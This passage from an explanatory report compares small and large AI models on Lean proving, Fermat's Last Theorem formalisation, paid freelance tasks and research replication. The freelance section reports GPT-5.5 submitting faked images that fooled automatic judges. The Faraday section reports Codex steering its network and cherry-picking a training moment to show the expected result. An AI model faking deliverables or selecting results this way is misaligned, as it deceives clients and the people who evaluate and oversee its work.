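| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 671 billion | 82.4% | 88.9% | 22 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | 84.6% | 90.2% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 32 billion | 88.1% | 92.2% | 43 |
| The same, revising its proofs | 32 billion | 90.4% | – | 57 |

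The 8-billion-parameter model leads DeepSeek's large model by about five problems with 32 attempts and three with 8,192, so it is safer to call them level. The 32-billion-parameter model's lead is much clearer. It solved 86 PutnamBench problems with 184 attempts and revision, while DeepSeek's large model solved 47 with 1,024 attempts. Both systems are specialised provers, so the comparison doesn't test whether a small specialised model can beat a large general one.

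The Goedel models can revise a failed proof by reading the compiler's error messages and trying again, up to twice in the standard setting. When Lin and colleagues removed the error messages, scores fell significantly, so a second try alone does not explain the gain from revision.

They also generated training problems of suitable difficulty. A failed proof often contains smaller statements that the prover could not prove, and Lean can extract these as new problems. Some of them are false, so the training data also included their negations. For problems stated in ordinary language, another model wrote easier versions of problems the prover had failed to solve and harder versions of those it had solved.

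DeepSeek's provers, including the 671-billion-parameter model that the small Goedel models beat, generated the first proofs the Goedel models trained on. The 671-billion-parameter model also supplied examples of corrected proofs. As with TinyGSM, the small models surpassed the model that helped train them through further training and a reliable way to recognise correct work.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

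Competition problems are precisely stated and usually have short proofs. Fermat's Last Theorem is the result that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of it is 129 pages long. A Lean version has to be far longer, because it must include every small step and prove many background results that a mathematician would cite.

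In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, using a general-purpose model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 theorems, and the agents wrote about six billion tokens to produce it. That is nearly 5,000 times the most that Goedel-Prover-V2 writes for one competition problem, which is 1.3 million tokens over 32 attempts with revision.

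The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent could look up which statements were ready to prove and work on one in a separate file without disturbing the others.

The agents also had to decide what was worth proving. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, they usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, one agent found that a lemma labelled as a few days' work depended on a theorem estimated to take months. Humans occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem.

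Although the model was general, Prove2Me is software made for mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me, in which 1,000 agents used ordinary programming tools and a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. One agent led and the rest took assignments. They finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the first run, and produced a proof a seventh as long. However, they had a considerable head start because they received a list of 60 statements that outlined the proof and 47 lemmas from the first proof.

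Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, the second run's two billion or so tokens would cost about $80,000, not counting the text the agents read.

Both Fermat runs translated a known argument, but general models have also found new ones. OpenAI credits a general-purpose reasoning model with disproving the main conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine describes a much larger effort from September 2026, in which 10,000 agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model showed that the equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in October,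 and that the proof was in Lean a day later.

Such results can be cheap. OpenAI said it had solved ten problems for under $2,000 each in tokens, and that each had seen no progress on its main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) points out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. These projects also didn't compare models, so they can't show how far a small prover would have got with the same budget.

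### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index measures whether agents can complete real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields that include 3D modelling, architecture, animation and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on the July 2026 results, reports that professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours per project and that the projects were worth over $144,000 in total, or about $600 each.

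An agent receives a client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The score is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent's model or product | Date | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
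| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of the model, which lists Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. On the full set, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is an increase from 6 projects to 99.

Better models are only part of the reason. By July, a second agent was inspecting each piece of work as a demanding client would and sending it back for changes. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, while the other two July models had $50. US export controls stopped its test after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest.

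These scores belong to leading commercial systems, so they leave open how far behind a small model would be. The cost of checking makes this kind of work hard for a small model in any case. Suppose that each attempt costs *a* in model fees, that checking it costs *c*, and that a share *p* of the attempts are acceptable. The average cost of one acceptable result is

(*a* + *c*) / *p*.

If checking is free, a small model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time costs $100 per success, while Claude Fable 5, at its full budget of $150 per attempt, costs about $930. But if a person has to spend $20 worth of time checking each attempt, the small model's cost per success rises to $2,100 and Fable 5's to only about $1,060. In Lean, checking costs almost nothing, so a small prover can afford 8,192 attempts.

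Replacing the human reviewers with a model did not work. The Center for AI Safety calibrated automatic judges on older agents, and these judges then overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Judges that are so easy to fool also make it harder to train a small specialist by reinforcement learning.

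The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against detailed marking criteria. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six newer tests, in which neither of these models nor any other entrant met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

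### Faraday

A small model did well on one kind of open-ended work in August 2026. The company Inherent trained Faraday, an agent with 27 billion parameters, to reproduce results from research papers. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) reports that Faraday outperformed agents using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Faraday could give instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran on GPT-5.5. By one estimate, GPT-5.5 has about 5 trillion parameters. Faraday decided what to investigate and how to fit the experiment into the time available, and Codex wrote much of the code. The comparison is therefore between GPT-5.5 with a small model trained to direct it and GPT-5.5 or Claude without one.

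Falck and colleagues made 310 tasks from 100 papers. For each task, they removed one figure from a paper and asked the agent to recreate the figure's result by running the experiment. The agent had an hour and one seventh of a graphics processor, so it often had to design a smaller experiment that tested the same claim. The 242 training tasks came from machine learning papers, and the 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to sciences such as chemistry.

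No program can say whether such a replication is good. Instead, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote marking criteria for each task without seeing the missing figure. A judge built on GPT-5.5 then spent up to ten minutes examining the agent's code, its record of work and the original figure. It gave a score from 0 to 1 for each of five things:

- how closely the new figure matched the original
- how well it supported the paper's claim
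- whether the experiment really tested that claim
- how well the agent used its computing time
- whether it had worked honestly

The average of the five was the reward. Inherent started from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and used a version of DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization, with eight attempts at each task. A long attempt can contain both good and bad decisions, so the judge also estimated how much each turn had contributed. If turn *k* has *n*ₖ tokens and weight *u*ₖ, the weights satisfy

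Σ *u*ₖ*n*ₖ = Σ *n*ₖ,

which shifts credit between turns without changing the total. With two turns of equal length, for example, the weights might be 0.5 and 1.5. For most of the training, Faraday directed the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, and Inherent switched to GPT-5.5 only for the last stage and the tests.

Faraday beat both Claude and Codex on 60% of the test tasks, a substantial lead given that three equally good agents would each come first about a third of the time. However, its average score was only 6% above Claude's and 8% above Codex's. It beat both on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those.

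The training made the difference. Untrained Qwen3.6-27B, with the same tools and the same access to GPT-5.5, ranked last among the agents, so GPT-5.5 was evidently less effective under its direction than alone. Falck and colleagues also had Claude rewrite Codex's instructions over 24 rounds, which hardly improved its results. They could not train GPT-5.5 itself on the tasks, and it might well beat Faraday if it were trained on them.

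Faraday and Codex differed in method, for example, on a paper that trained a network to produce precisely timed signals. When training failed at first, Faraday's coding agent began to set the network's parameters by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. Codex, working alone, steered its network towards the desired behaviour and then selected a moment in training that showed the expected result. Inherent's *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes the lead as especially large in meta-learning, structural biology and materials science.

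The scoring is the weakest part of the evidence. On tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed about them, the rank correlation between the judge and human experts was only 0.19, which means they put about 60% of pairs of attempts in the same order, where chance would give 50%. Two experts agreed on about 65% of pairs, so people also find these replications hard to rank. The judge agreed with itself much more often, at about 83%, and Faraday had been trained to get high scores from it.

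In a separate comparison, experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases. But Falck and colleagues had picked cases where the judge already saw a strong advantage for Faraday, so, as they acknowledge, the result doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday's work on average.

### Sending the easy calls to a small model

An agent may call a language model hundreds of times in one job. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues argue that most of these calls are narrow, so small models should handle them, and a large model should handle only the hard calls. Pulling a date out of an email, for instance, does not require a large model.

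The potential savings are large. If a share *s* of the calls goes to a model that costs a fraction *f* as much per call, the total falls to

1 − *s*(1 − *f*)

of its original level. Sending 80% of the calls to a model that costs a twentieth as much cuts the bill by 76%.

One objection to giving most of the work to a small model is that small errors add up. Suppose a job takes 100 calls and any mistake ruins it. A large model that gets 99.9% of its calls right finishes 90% of such jobs. If 80 of the calls go to a small model that is right 99% of the time, only 44% succeed. Each successful job still costs about half as much in model fees, provided someone can spot the failures cheaply. On freelance projects, where checking needs an expert, the saving could easily disappear.

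Lin and colleagues describe DSP+, in which a general DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters sketches a proof and specialised provers fill in the small steps. DSP+ solved 23 PutnamBench problems in 128 attempts, while the 32-billion-parameter Goedel prover alone solved 43 in 32 attempts. DSP+ came out earlier and had to use older provers, so the division of labour may not explain its lower score.

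The system in *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) reverses the order. It first gives the whole theorem to Goedel-Prover-V2, and breaks the theorem into smaller statements only if that fails. Lean detects every failed proof, so the system doesn't have to predict which theorems will be hard. Without a checker, an agent needs another way to recognise when a task is too hard for the small model. FlyBy-4B had to learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

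Faraday's division of labour is almost the opposite of what Belcak and colleagues recommend. The small model made the broad decisions, and the large one carried out specific coding jobs. This worked only because Inherent had trained the small model for its role, so a small model's suitability for a call depends on its training as well as on how narrow the call is.

### Newer, or only smaller

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of scoring 75% on a graduate-level science test fell much faster than that, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

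The 13-fold rate gives a rough way to convert money into time. If the model that can do a job costs *g* times too much, the wait until an affordable one appears is about

log *g* / log 13 years.

At that rate, a fourfold gap closes in six and a half months and a hundredfold gap in 21 months. The estimate is for a fixed score, and the best models keep improving in the meantime. It also includes everything that makes results cheaper, such as better hardware and training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using smaller models.

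Inkling-Small, released in July 2026, shows why comparisons of models by size should account for when each was trained. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that the model, with 276 billion parameters, roughly matches the company's earlier Inkling, which has 975 billion. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Inkling-Small scored 31.6% and Inkling 29.7%. But Inkling-Small began training later, with improved data and methods, and learned partly from Inkling through on-policy distillation. It then had two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Inkling still leads in knowledge and factual accuracy.

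The next table compares this pair with two pairs in which both models belong to the same generation. GDPval-AA rates agents by comparing their work on professional tasks, and τ³-Banking tests them on customer service at a bank.

| Model | GDPval-AA v2 rating | τ³-Banking |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 1238 | 23.7% |
| Inkling-Small (newer) | 1269 | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1306 | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (smaller) | 1189 | 22.9% |
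| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 1265 | 9.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 (smaller) | 1145 | 6.6% |

Within a generation, the larger model leads on both tests. Its lead of about 120 rating points on GDPval-AA means it would win roughly two thirds of direct comparisons. Inkling-Small leads Inkling by 31 points on GDPval-AA, which corresponds to winning 54% of comparisons, and it does less than a quarter of the arithmetic per task. But it trails Inkling by eight points on the banking test.

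The Lean provers make it easier to separate the effects of size and training. Increasing DeepSeek-Prover-V2 from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters raised its score on MiniF2F by 6.8 points with 32 attempts per problem. The 8-billion-parameter Goedel prover, released a few months later, scored 9 points above DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. Improvements in training over those months, starting from the large model's proofs, therefore raised the score more than making the model 96 times larger. But the larger of the two Goedel models, trained in the same way, scored 3.5 points above the smaller one.
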